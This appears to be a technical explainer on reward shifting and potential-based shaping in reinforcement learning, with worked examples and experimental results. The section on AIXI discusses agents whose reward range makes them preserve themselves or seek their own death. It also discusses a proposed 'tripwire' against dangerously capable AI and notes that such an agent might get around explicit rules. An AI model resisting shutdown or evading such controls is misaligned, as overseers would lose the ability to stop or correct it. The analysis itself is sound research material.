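With discounting, a plain difference in potential can still reward the agent for going in a loop. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loop from a state with potential 3 to one with potential 6 and back. The plain differences are +3 and −3, but the agent receives the −3 one step later, so it counts as only −2.7 and the loop's total is +0.3. With the $\gamma$ in the formula, the first step gives 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 and the second gives 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, which is discounted to −2.97. The total is then −0.57.

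This loss might seem to discourage loops that the original task allows, but the agent recovers it later. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the shaping rewards over a whole run of $N$ steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. In a task that never ends, the discount factor shrinks the last term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. If the agent starts in a state with potential 3, shaping always lowers its return by 3. An agent that goes round the loop loses 0.57 on the way and 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 afterwards, which also adds up to 3.

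Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The reduction differs between states, but it is the same for all the actions the agent can choose from in any one state, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward that depends on the step taken can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment has no other safe option. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

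Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding $c$ to every reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential. For $c = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential is 10, so every value falls by 10, as in the first calculation.

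Müller and Kudenko also describe how the sign of a single shaping reward can be misleading. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that moves from a potential of 9 to 9.5 receives 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45, so it is penalized for getting closer to the goal. If the potentials are negative, an agent that moves from −9 down to −9.5 receives +0.45, so it is rewarded for moving away. These signs don't change which policy is best, but they can mislead an agent early in training, before its estimates account for later rewards.

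The designer can keep improving the potentials during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds when the potentials change.

### The potential where a run stops

If a run ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains, and its value depends on where the agent finished. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. But the designer has mistakenly given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with potential 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards are 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for the first and 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the first. This happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about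 0.1.

Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a run stops. The two options then earn 0 and 100 again. In Klassen's row of squares, the final step would earn 100 − 9 = 91 instead of 100, cancelling the 9 the agent had collected on the way, and the direct route would be worth 97, as in the original task. Klassen instead gives the goal a potential of 9, which is harmless in that example because every run ends at the same goal and nothing is discounted, so all finished runs gain the same 9. With discounting, an early finish would gain more than a late one.

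The condition also covers runs that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. If a robot is in an ordinary state when time runs out, that state's potential must count as zero for that run. The state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

A potential that meets this condition can remove every positive reward from a task. In the three-square maze, the best policy gives the squares values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the designer uses these values as the potentials, with zero for the pit and the exit, and $\gamma = 0.9$:

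| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 to square 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Square 2 to square 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Square 3 to the exit | +10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Square 3 to square 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 |
| Square 2 to square 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 |
| Square 1 to the pit | −10 | −10 − 8.1 = −18.1 |

Every correct step earns 0, including the one that reaches the exit, and every wrong step brings an immediate penalty. The robot no longer has to look ahead, because it can identify a mistake from the reward for that step alone.

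A designer who knew these values would not need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is a guess at them. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a square grid and received a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square 8 steps from the goal has a potential of −10, and the goal itself has a potential of 0, as Grześ's condition requires.

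## When an episode can end, zero acquires a meaning

In an endless task, a reward shift is harmless because every policy collects the added constant equally often. If an episode can end, the agent collects the constant only until then, so adding $c$ to every reward changes the return of a run of $N$ steps by

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, this is simply $cN$. A positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

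An agent receives no more reward after a terminal state, so the value of that state is 0, and adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change it. Continuing is therefore worse than stopping if each step gives a reward of −1, and better if each step gives +1. Bowling and colleagues compared each step with nothing happening, which is an option the agent has when it can end its episode.

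### A near pit and a distant goal

Suppose a robot stands one step from a pit, which gives −10, and 25 steps from a goal, which gives +10. The designer also gives a reward of $c$ for every step, including the last, and doesn't discount. The pit then returns $-10 + c$ and the goal returns $10 + 25c$:

| Reward per step | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −11 | −15 | Pit |
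| −0.5 | −10.5 | −2.5 | Goal |
| 0 | −10 | 10 | Goal |
| +1 | −9 | 35 | Avoid both for as long as possible |

The two exits are equally good when the reward per step, $c$, satisfies $-10 + c = 10 + 25c$, which gives $c = -20/24$, or about −0.83. If $c is lower than that, the robot does best to jump into the pit. If $c$ is +1, the robot does better to avoid both exits, since 100 steps of wandering return more than a direct walk to the goal.

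The designer probably added the step cost to make the robot hurry, since with a reward of 0 per step, a walk of 25 steps and one of 2,500 both return 10. But the cost that works depends on the distance to the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, the pit becomes the better choice once each step costs more than about 0.2, so a cost of 0.5, which worked on the smaller map, sends the robot into the pit.

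An untrained robot may also learn to enter the pit even when the penalty per step is low enough that walking straight to the goal would be best, because it hasn't learned to do that yet. If it wanders for 200 steps before it finds the goal, a penalty of 0.5 per step gives it a return of −90, compared with −10.5 for the pit.

Discounting makes an endless episode less attractive. A robot next to the goal can enter it and receive $10 + c$, or stay out forever and collect $c$ per step, for a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, entering is worth 11 and staying out is worth 10, so the robot enters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying out is worth 100, so the robot stays out.

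The designer can restore the invariance by continuing to count the constant after the episode ends. The later constants have a total discounted value of $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, which can be added to the reward for the last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = -1$, the last step's reward changes by −1 for that step and −9 for all later steps. Every return then falls by 10, whichever exit the robot takes and however long it needs. Grześ's condition for shaping leads to the same correction, because a shift of −1 corresponds to a potential of 10 in every state, and the condition requires the potential to be zero at the end.

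Often, however, the designer wants the penalty for each step to affect the policy. The chapter *Dynamic Programming* in the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto has a four-by-four grid in which every move gives −1 until the agent reaches one of two opposite corners. The best policy is to take the shortest path to a corner, so the value of each other square is minus the number of moves needed, from −1 to −3. The agent has a clear goal even though no reward is positive, because reaching a corner stops the losses. If every move gave +1, the best policy would be never to finish.

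### A robot that slips

An example in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence adds risk to the problem. A robot moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, starting at the bottom left. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square from the left in the middle row. Each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of going to each side. A robot that bumps into a wall or the edge stays where it is.

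The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* gives every square except the exits the same step reward, without discounting, and shows how the best policy changes with it:

| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.65 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.45 to −0.085 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Prefer the safer, longer route, but still take a small risk next to −1 |
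| −0.022 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The book's third edition gives the two lowest boundaries as −1.6284 and −0.4278, but solving the equations for the grid gives −1.6497 and −0.4526. The table lists these solved values, rounded. The other boundaries match the book's.

When the step reward is below −1.65, a robot at the start walks towards the −1 exit, four moves away, instead of the +1 exit, five moves away. When the step reward is between −0.45 and −0.085, it walks towards the +1 exit. Two routes reach that exit in five moves, and Gao (2021) notes in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that the robot starts on the one along the left edge because it is safer.

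In the square to the left of the −1 exit, the robot must trade time against risk. Moving up takes it towards the +1 exit, but with a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit. If it pushes left against the wall instead, it can't slip into the −1 exit, but it stays where it is 80% of the time and slides up or down otherwise, so it needs five attempts on average to leave the square. Hahsler's *MDP*, which works through the example in the programming language R, calculates that with a step reward of −0.04, moving up is worth 0.700 and pushing against the wall is worth 0.681. Once the step reward rises above about −0.027, the extra steps reduce the total reward so little that pushing against the wall becomes the better choice.

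Hahsler's values are all 0.04 higher than the book's because he applies no step penalty to the move into an exit. Every run therefore incurs one fewer penalty, and the best policy stays the same.

When the step reward is positive, the robot avoids the exits. In the three squares from which it could enter one, it always moves in a direction that cannot take it there. In every other square, it can move in any direction. Its total reward is infinite, although it never reaches the goal.

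### Imitators that linger or quit

A designer who writes the rewards by hand can see whether they are positive, but in *adversarial imitation learning* the rewards come from a neural network. The agent receives recordings of an expert but no rewards from the task. The network, called the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It gives each step a number $D$, which is close to 1 if the step looks like the expert's and close to 0 if it doesn't. The agent gets a higher reward for steps with a higher $D$.

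Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compared three common formulas for turning $D$ into a reward. With natural logarithms, they give:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank steps in the same order. But the first never gives a negative reward, so it favours long episodes, and the second never gives a positive one, so it favours short episodes. Both preferences hold whatever the expert does in the recordings.

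A task with three states shows the problem with positive rewards. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both runs, so a perfectly trained discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$ and a reward of 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so it gets $D = 2/3$ and a reward of 1.10. The step back never appears in the expert's run, so it earns 0.

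With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's run returns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The run with the detour returns 2.44, because it collects the reward for the first step twice. The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as a mistake, but the lowest reward it can give is 0, so the step only delays the agent's later rewards a little. The expert's run would have the higher return only with a discount factor below about 0.73.

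Kostrikov and colleagues saw the same failure on a simulated robot arm. One task was to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and a second was to push one block next to another. With rewards that were always positive, the arm failed completely to learn from 600 demonstrations that people had given in virtual reality.

The same bias helps on the hopper, the one-legged robot that Li and colleagues also used, because a run ends when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave $D = 0.5$ for every step, so the hopper earned 0.69 per step whatever it did and was trained without demonstrations. It reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than direct imitation of the expert. A good score on the hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate anything.

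Rewards that are always negative cause trouble on tasks like the hopper, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. The third formula allows both signs but still has this problem early in training, when the agent moves so differently from the expert that the discriminator easily recognises its steps. $D$ is then low, so most rewards are negative, and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

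Kostrikov and colleagues repaired this by letting the discriminator judge the end as well. They treat the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters and never leaves. A standard absorbing state gives a reward of 0 for ever. Theirs gives a learned reward $r_a$, so the last step of an episode, with its own reward $r_T$, is worth

$$r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

A flag added to each state's description makes this possible by marking whether the episode is over. If the expert finishes quickly, the recordings contain the absorbing state, and the discriminator can learn to give it a high reward. The discriminator can also learn to give it a low reward if only the agent's episodes end, because the agent keeps falling. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a learned reward of $r_a = 0.3$ for the absorbing state adds almost 30 to the return at the last step, so a small change in $r_a$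 has a large effect. In practice, using the formula made training much less stable than adding the absorbing state to the data and letting the agent learn its value step by step. With the absorbing state in the data, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The correction has the same form as the extra reward that restores the invariance in the pit example. Here, though, the discriminator can learn from the expert's demonstrations how desirable it is to finish, while a designer without demonstrations has to decide that directly.

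### Reward ranges and death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in idealised agents. The best known of these agents is AIXI, a mathematical model of a general learning agent. It considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about it.

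In AIXI's calculations, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. If an agent gives one observation a probability of 60%, another 30% and all others zero, its chance of dying at that step is 10%.

They proved that an agent that maximises its return treats such a death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. This 0 follows from the formula for the return, because a future that doesn't happen adds nothing to the sum, so nobody has to write it into the agent.

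Two further theorems concern an agent that already knows its environment. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Suppose a life brings 0.7 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Living forever is then worth 7, and death is worth 0. If the designer shifts the scale to run from −1 to 0, the same life brings −0.3 per step and is worth −3, while death is still worth 0.

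Without an explicit death state, the range of rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. The range matters only if the agent can bring about its own end. Adding an explicit death state removes this dependence, provided that the designer shifts that state's reward along with all the others.

AIXI does not know its environment, and its estimate of its risk of dying can become badly wrong. Suppose an agent initially considers two environments equally likely. They look the same, but one has a 10% chance of killing it at each step and the other is safe. If the agent survives ten steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous environment falls to about 26%, and after fifty steps to about 0.5%, even if that environment is the real one. Only death would be evidence of the danger, and a dead agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions,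 AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual course of action falls to zero, however high the true chance is.

An agent can continue to believe that actions it has never tried would kill it. In one example, an agent can stay put safely or jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, it learns nothing about the fall, so it can go on believing that the cliff is deadly.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a *tripwire*, a mechanism that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerously capable. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Other tripwires need an explicit rule, which a sufficiently intelligent agent might get around. Martin and colleagues present the proposal as tentative and warn that an agent seeking its own death would also be a safety risk. The theorems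 show only that the agent prefers its own end and do not limit the damage it may do to reach it. Designing a safe way for it to stop would be a significant, separate problem.

### Keeping walking robots on their feet

Walking robots face this problem early in training. A designer may reward a robot for moving at the right speed and subtract penalties for wasted effort and jerky movement. An untrained robot moves badly, so it might get 0.2 per step for its speed and lose 0.5 in penalties, a total of −0.3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying up forever at this level gives a return of −30. If a fall ends the episode, falling at once gives a return of −0.3, so the robot learns to fall.

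*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends an episode when the character falls. If episodes continued after a fall, the early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity to model these hopeless situations. The character also receives 0 for the time that remained in the episode. This is meant to discourage falling, but it works only if the character could have earned more than 0 by staying up.

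One remedy is a penalty for falling. In the example above, it has to exceed 29.7, the total of the later penalties the robot avoids by falling, so a fall penalty of 10 would not be enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, any fall penalty above 2.7 would be enough, because the agent gives much less weight to later penalties.

The designer can also add a constant *survival bonus* for every step the robot stays up. A bonus of 0.5 turns the total of −0.3 into +0.2. The bonus is an ordinary reward shift, and here the designer wants it to change the best policy.

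Clipping the total reward at zero has a similar purpose. A total of −0.3 becomes 0, so the robot no longer gains by falling. But a total of −3 also becomes 0, so a much worse movement gets the same reward. If every step comes out at 0, staying up earns no more than falling, and the robot starts to learn only when some steps earn a positive total. A designer who also uses a fall penalty has to subtract it after the clipping, which would otherwise remove it.

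A smoother alternative multiplies the task reward by an exponential of the penalties:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} \times e^{\,k\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the sum of the penalties, which is zero or negative, and $k$ is a positive number that sets how much they matter. With $k = 1$, a task reward of 0.2 and penalties of −0.5 give 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.12. If the penalties grow to −3, the reward shrinks to 0.01. The total never falls below zero as long as the task reward doesn't, and the robot still gets more reward for moving smoothly. But the penalties have no effect when the task reward is 0, so a robot that is making no progress can't learn anything from them.

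The survival bonus, the clipping and the exponential all favour long episodes, just as positive rewards do in imitation learning. This suits a robot that should keep walking, but if the robot should reach a place quickly and then stop, the same methods can teach it to delay its arrival.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) uses a different arrangement for a robot that has to reach a target location. The robot receives penalties throughout the episode, for example for collisions, high joint torques and abrupt changes of action, but the task reward counts only at the end. The penalties are larger while the robot is walking. Because it gets no reward for speed at each step, it doesn't constantly have to trade speed against smooth movement. Early in training, it also receives a shaping reward for any movement in the right direction.

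If a robot can end such an episode early, the final reward has to outweigh all the penalties, even after discounting. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, each step gives a reward of −0.01 and the final reward is 10. Without discounting, the return is 10 − 5 = 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final reward is worth only 0.07 at the start, while the penalties add up to −0.99, so falling on the first step is better. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the final reward is worth 6.07 and the penalties add up to −3.94, so walking is better.

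## Starting values, exploration and the sign of the reward

In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, but the agent still has to find that policy. It usually starts with an estimate of zero for every action, and the constant determines whether that estimate is too high or too low.

The wind turbine controller described earlier receives a reward of 0.8 per step for turning the blades and 0.5 for leaving them alone. Suppose it uses Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, always picks the action with the higher estimate, and happens to leave the blades alone on its first step. The estimate for leaving them alone rises to 0.05 while the estimate for turning stays at 0, so the controller keeps leaving the blades alone. The estimate for leaving them alone climbs towards 5, and the controller never tries turning, which is worth 8.

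If we subtract 1 from both rewards, leaving the blades alone earns −0.5 and its estimate falls to −0.05. That is below the untried action's estimate of 0, so the controller tries turning the blades. Turning earns −0.2, so its estimate falls more slowly. The controller switches back and forth, always choosing the action with the higher estimate. Eventually the estimate for leaving the blades alone drops below −2, the true value of turning, and from then on the controller always turns the blades.

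### A shift is a different start

A controller with the original rewards would behave in the same way if its estimates started at 10:

| Rewards for turning and leaving | Starting estimates | Error after leaving once | New estimate for leaving | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.05 | Leaving |
| −0.2 and −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | Turning |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | 9.95 | Turning |

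This holds for any constant $c$. Suppose two agents have the same experiences. One receives $R + c$ and starts from 0, while the other receives $R$ and starts from $-c/(1-\gamma)$. The first agent's estimates are then all higher by $c/(1-\gamma)$. Let $Q$ be the second agent's estimate for the action it has just taken, and $Q_{\text{next}}$ its highest estimate for the next step. The first agent's prediction error is

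$$(R+c) + \gamma\left(Q_{\text{next}} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right) - \left(Q + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right) = R + \gamma\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q$$

The terms with $c$ cancel, so both agents have the same error and change their estimates by the same amount. The gap between their estimates never changes. Since this gap is the same for every action, the same action has the highest estimate for both agents, and they make the same choices.

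With $\gamma = 0.9$, shifting every reward by −1 is equivalent to starting the value estimates at +10, and shifting by +1 is equivalent to starting them at −10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the equivalent starting values are +100 and −100. Starting values above the true values are *optimistic*. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so the agent moves on to actions it has tried less often. Starting values below the true values are *pessimistic*, and the agent tends to stay with the first action that turns out better than estimated. Too much optimism wastes time because the agent has to try every action many times before its estimates fall close to the true values.

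If the task can end, the terms don't cancel on the last step, because the value of a terminal state is fixed at 0 for both agents. A negative shift then also makes ending more attractive, as it did for the robot near the pit.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved more generally that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose starting values are raised by the potential, provided both have the same experiences. A constant shift is the case in which every state has the same potential. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions under which shaping and starting values have equal effects unrealistically strict. It also cites earlier work on agents that mostly take the best-looking action and sometimes a random one. These agents' learning speed depended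 on how optimistic their starting values were compared with the potentials.

Optimistic starting values are not always best. When the three-square maze was shaped with its true values as potentials, every correct step earned 0 and every wrong step lost at least 1.71. If an agent's estimates start at 0, a correct step produces no prediction error. The estimate for that step stays level with those of the untried actions, so the agent may still try the wrong ones. Müller and Kudenko, who tested this kind of shaping on a 25-by-25 grid, reason that learning should be fastest when the estimates start slightly below zero, because the first correct step then raises its own estimate above the others and the agent can keep choosing it.

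### Wandering until the goal

If an agent's value estimates start at 0 and it earns 0 until it reaches a goal, every prediction error before then is also 0. The agent learns nothing from these steps, and all actions keep the same estimated value, so it chooses among them at random until it first reaches the goal.

Suppose an agent starts in the first of 20 rooms. Each room has one door to the next room and one door back to the first, and the goal is behind the last room. An agent that chooses doors at random has to pick the forward door 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Each additional room roughly doubles this number.

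If every step gives a reward of −1 instead, a door the agent has used has a lower estimate than one it hasn't, so the agent favors doors it has used less. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, no door's estimate can fall below its true value, which is −21 at worst. The 40 estimates can fall by a total of 630, and almost every step lowers their sum by 1. The agent therefore reaches the goal within about 650 steps, even if it is unlucky.

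Earlier researchers had concluded that, on tasks like this, an agent without prior knowledge needs at least exponentially many steps unless its algorithm is extended. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a simple change to the task, either penalising every action or changing the starting values, is enough to avoid this. Either works because shifting the rewards is equivalent to changing the starting values.

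Mountain Car is a standard test with a step penalty. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so the car has to back up the left slope and gain speed on the way down. Each step gives −1 until the car reaches the top. If the shortest solution takes 120 steps, the best possible return is −120 without discounting, so starting estimates of zero are far too optimistic. Each attempt that leaves the car in the valley lowers the estimates for the actions just tried, so the agent tries others and reaches new positions and speeds. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the agent learns the task without taking any deliberately random actions.

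Subtracting 1 from every reward turns a task with 0 per step and +1 at the goal into one with −1 per step and 0 at the goal. If the agent discounts future rewards, the shortest route is best under both, so a designer can choose whichever is learned faster. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tests whether a car in a valley learns faster when it is sent back to its start at random moments. With the step penalty, resetting made little difference even in a valley that extended further to the left, and very frequent resets slowed learning slightly. The paper's explanation is that the penalty gives the agent information on every step, so finding the goal is no longer the main difficulty. However, in the standard valley, a car rewarded only at the goal also found it reliably without resets, so a step penalty matters most where random movement rarely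 reaches the goal.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) also found that, in environments small enough for the value estimates to fit in a table, Q-learning learned faster from a penalty for each step than from a reward at the goal. In the *Tiered Reward* (2022) experiments, however, agents learned faster from rewards that rise in tiers towards the goal than from −1 per step and +1 at the end.

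### Neural networks and curiosity

Large tasks need a neural network instead of a table. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the equivalence to this case. An untrained network typically outputs values near zero, so a negative shift again makes these starting values optimistic. The effect is less tidy than in a table because each update to a network also changes its estimates for similar situations the agent hasn't visited.

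Sun and colleagues first used a maze in which the agent starts in one corner and receives +1 only in the opposite corner. Shifting every reward down by a constant made Q-learning much faster, and it also outperformed a common method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states. They then subtracted 0.5 from every reward in Mountain Car and four other navigation tasks, and this helped a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network.

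Sun and colleagues also found that a reward meant to encourage exploration can hinder it. Random Network Distillation gives the agent a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations. The bonus is never negative, and at the start everything is unfamiliar, so every action earns about 1 extra. This is equivalent to shifting all rewards up, which makes the agent's starting estimates pessimistic. DQN with the usual bonus did worse than DQN without it, but did better after they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive. The agent also has to visit a new situation before it can collect a curiosity bonus, whereas optimistic estimates make the situation attractive before the first visit.

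These tasks end at the goal, so the constants also change how much the agent gains by finishing early. This effect works in the same direction as the change in exploration, and the comparisons don't separate the two.

A pessimistic start is useful in offline learning, where caution helps. Sun and colleagues found that adding a positive constant to the rewards improved two cautious offline algorithms, while adding a negative constant made them worse. For simulated robots that learn by trial and error, they trained three value networks on the same experiences, with rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one network at random for each policy update. This method outperformed the standard algorithm in all five environments. They acknowledge that there is not yet a theory for choosing the constant.

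### How many guesses per round

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested shifts on OneMax, a puzzle similar to Mastermind with two colours. A *genetic algorithm*, which makes new guesses by changing and recombining earlier ones, has to find a hidden string of $n$ zeros and ones. The only feedback on each guess is the number of correct positions. In each round, the learning agent sees the best score so far and decides how many new guesses the algorithm should make.

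Its reward is the improvement in the score minus the number of guesses in that round. Most rewards are therefore negative even before any shift. Nguyen and colleagues trained a variant of DQN ten times for each setting, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The table gives the average number of guesses needed by the best policies they found, so lower is better:

| Added to every reward | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 200$ | $n = 300$ |
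|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 282 | 679 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| +1 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,581 |
| 0 | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Formula from theory | 272 | 583 | 1,233 | 1,883 |
| Near-optimal policy | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

Every negative shift did better than no shift, and every positive one did worse. The agent also learned more steadily with negative shifts. With the best one, around 90% of the policies that Nguyen and colleagues checked during training were about as good as the formula on puzzles of up to 200 positions. With positive shifts, training failed completely on puzzles of more than 50 positions.

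Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures to too little exploration. Without a shift, the agent often got stuck on the smallest number of guesses in every round. Having it act randomly in up to half of its steps barely helped, but a shift of −3 made its policy change much more during training.

However, a run of OneMax ends when the program finds the string or reaches a time limit, so a shift also changes the agent's incentives. Suppose one large round of 16 guesses makes as much progress as eight small rounds of two. Both use 16 guesses, but with a shift of −3 per round, the total penalty is 19 for the large round and 40 for the small ones. The shift therefore penalises the habit of using small rounds, in which the agent got stuck.

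A later experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) varied the discount factor, and its results support the view that exploration was not the only problem. With 300 positions, no shift and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent needed 8.6 guesses per position. Without discounting it needed 6.0, fewer than the 6.3 needed with the theoretical formula. Runs often last more than 100 rounds, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent gives little weight to rewards beyond that point, so saving guesses now seems better than finishing sooner.

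With a negative shift, the order reversed. The agent needed 6.0 guesses per position with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6.3 without discounting, where it also learned much less steadily. One likely reason is that the shift accumulates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shift of −3 can lower a value by at most 300. Without discounting, it lowers the value by 3 for every remaining round, however many there are, so starting values of zero can be much too optimistic.

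The best constant also depended on the size of the puzzle, so in their first study Nguyen and colleagues set it automatically. They took the median reward during an initial period of random actions and used minus one fifth of its absolute value. This agent needed fewer guesses than the formula on 500 positions (3,040 against 3,237) and slightly more on 2,000 (13,600 against 13,362).

### Five rewards for defending a network

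The OneMax experiments changed the sign of some rewards and the incentive to finish at the same time. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used episodes that always last 100 steps, so no agent can gain by ending one early.

In Bates and colleagues' main simulator, a network is a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 computers, or *nodes*. The attacker enters at a fixed node and attacks on 90% of its turns, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in most of the experiments, place a decoy. The order of moves within each step also varied: attacker first, defender first or random.

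They compared five rewards, with 25 training runs for each reward, network size and order of moves. They then measured the average number of compromised nodes, including nodes that the defender repaired before the step was over. This measure doesn't depend on the reward, so it allows a fair comparison. They trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which changes the probabilities of actions directly, and with DQN:

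| Reward | Received at each step | Compromised nodes, PPO | Compromised nodes, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 | 1.48 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | 10.29 | 5.98 |
| Sparse positive and negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | 6.29 | 3.80 |
| Complex dense negative | The same, plus penalties for costly actions | 6.21 | 5.44 |

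The two rewards that include a positive number did best with both algorithms, but their sign may not be the reason, because the rewards also differ in which events trigger them. The agent receives the +1 only when the network is completely safe, and the −1 of the sparse negative reward only when everything is lost.

To separate these explanations, Bates and colleagues took the sparse positive reward and subtracted 1. A safe network then earned 0 and any compromise earned −1, so the agent received only penalties. On a network of 10 nodes with decoys available, PPO gave these results:

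| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if safe, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0 if safe, otherwise −1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.22 |
| −1 if every node is compromised, otherwise 0 | 7.39 | 6.84 | 8.18 |
| −1 for each compromised node | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |
| +1 for each safe node | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

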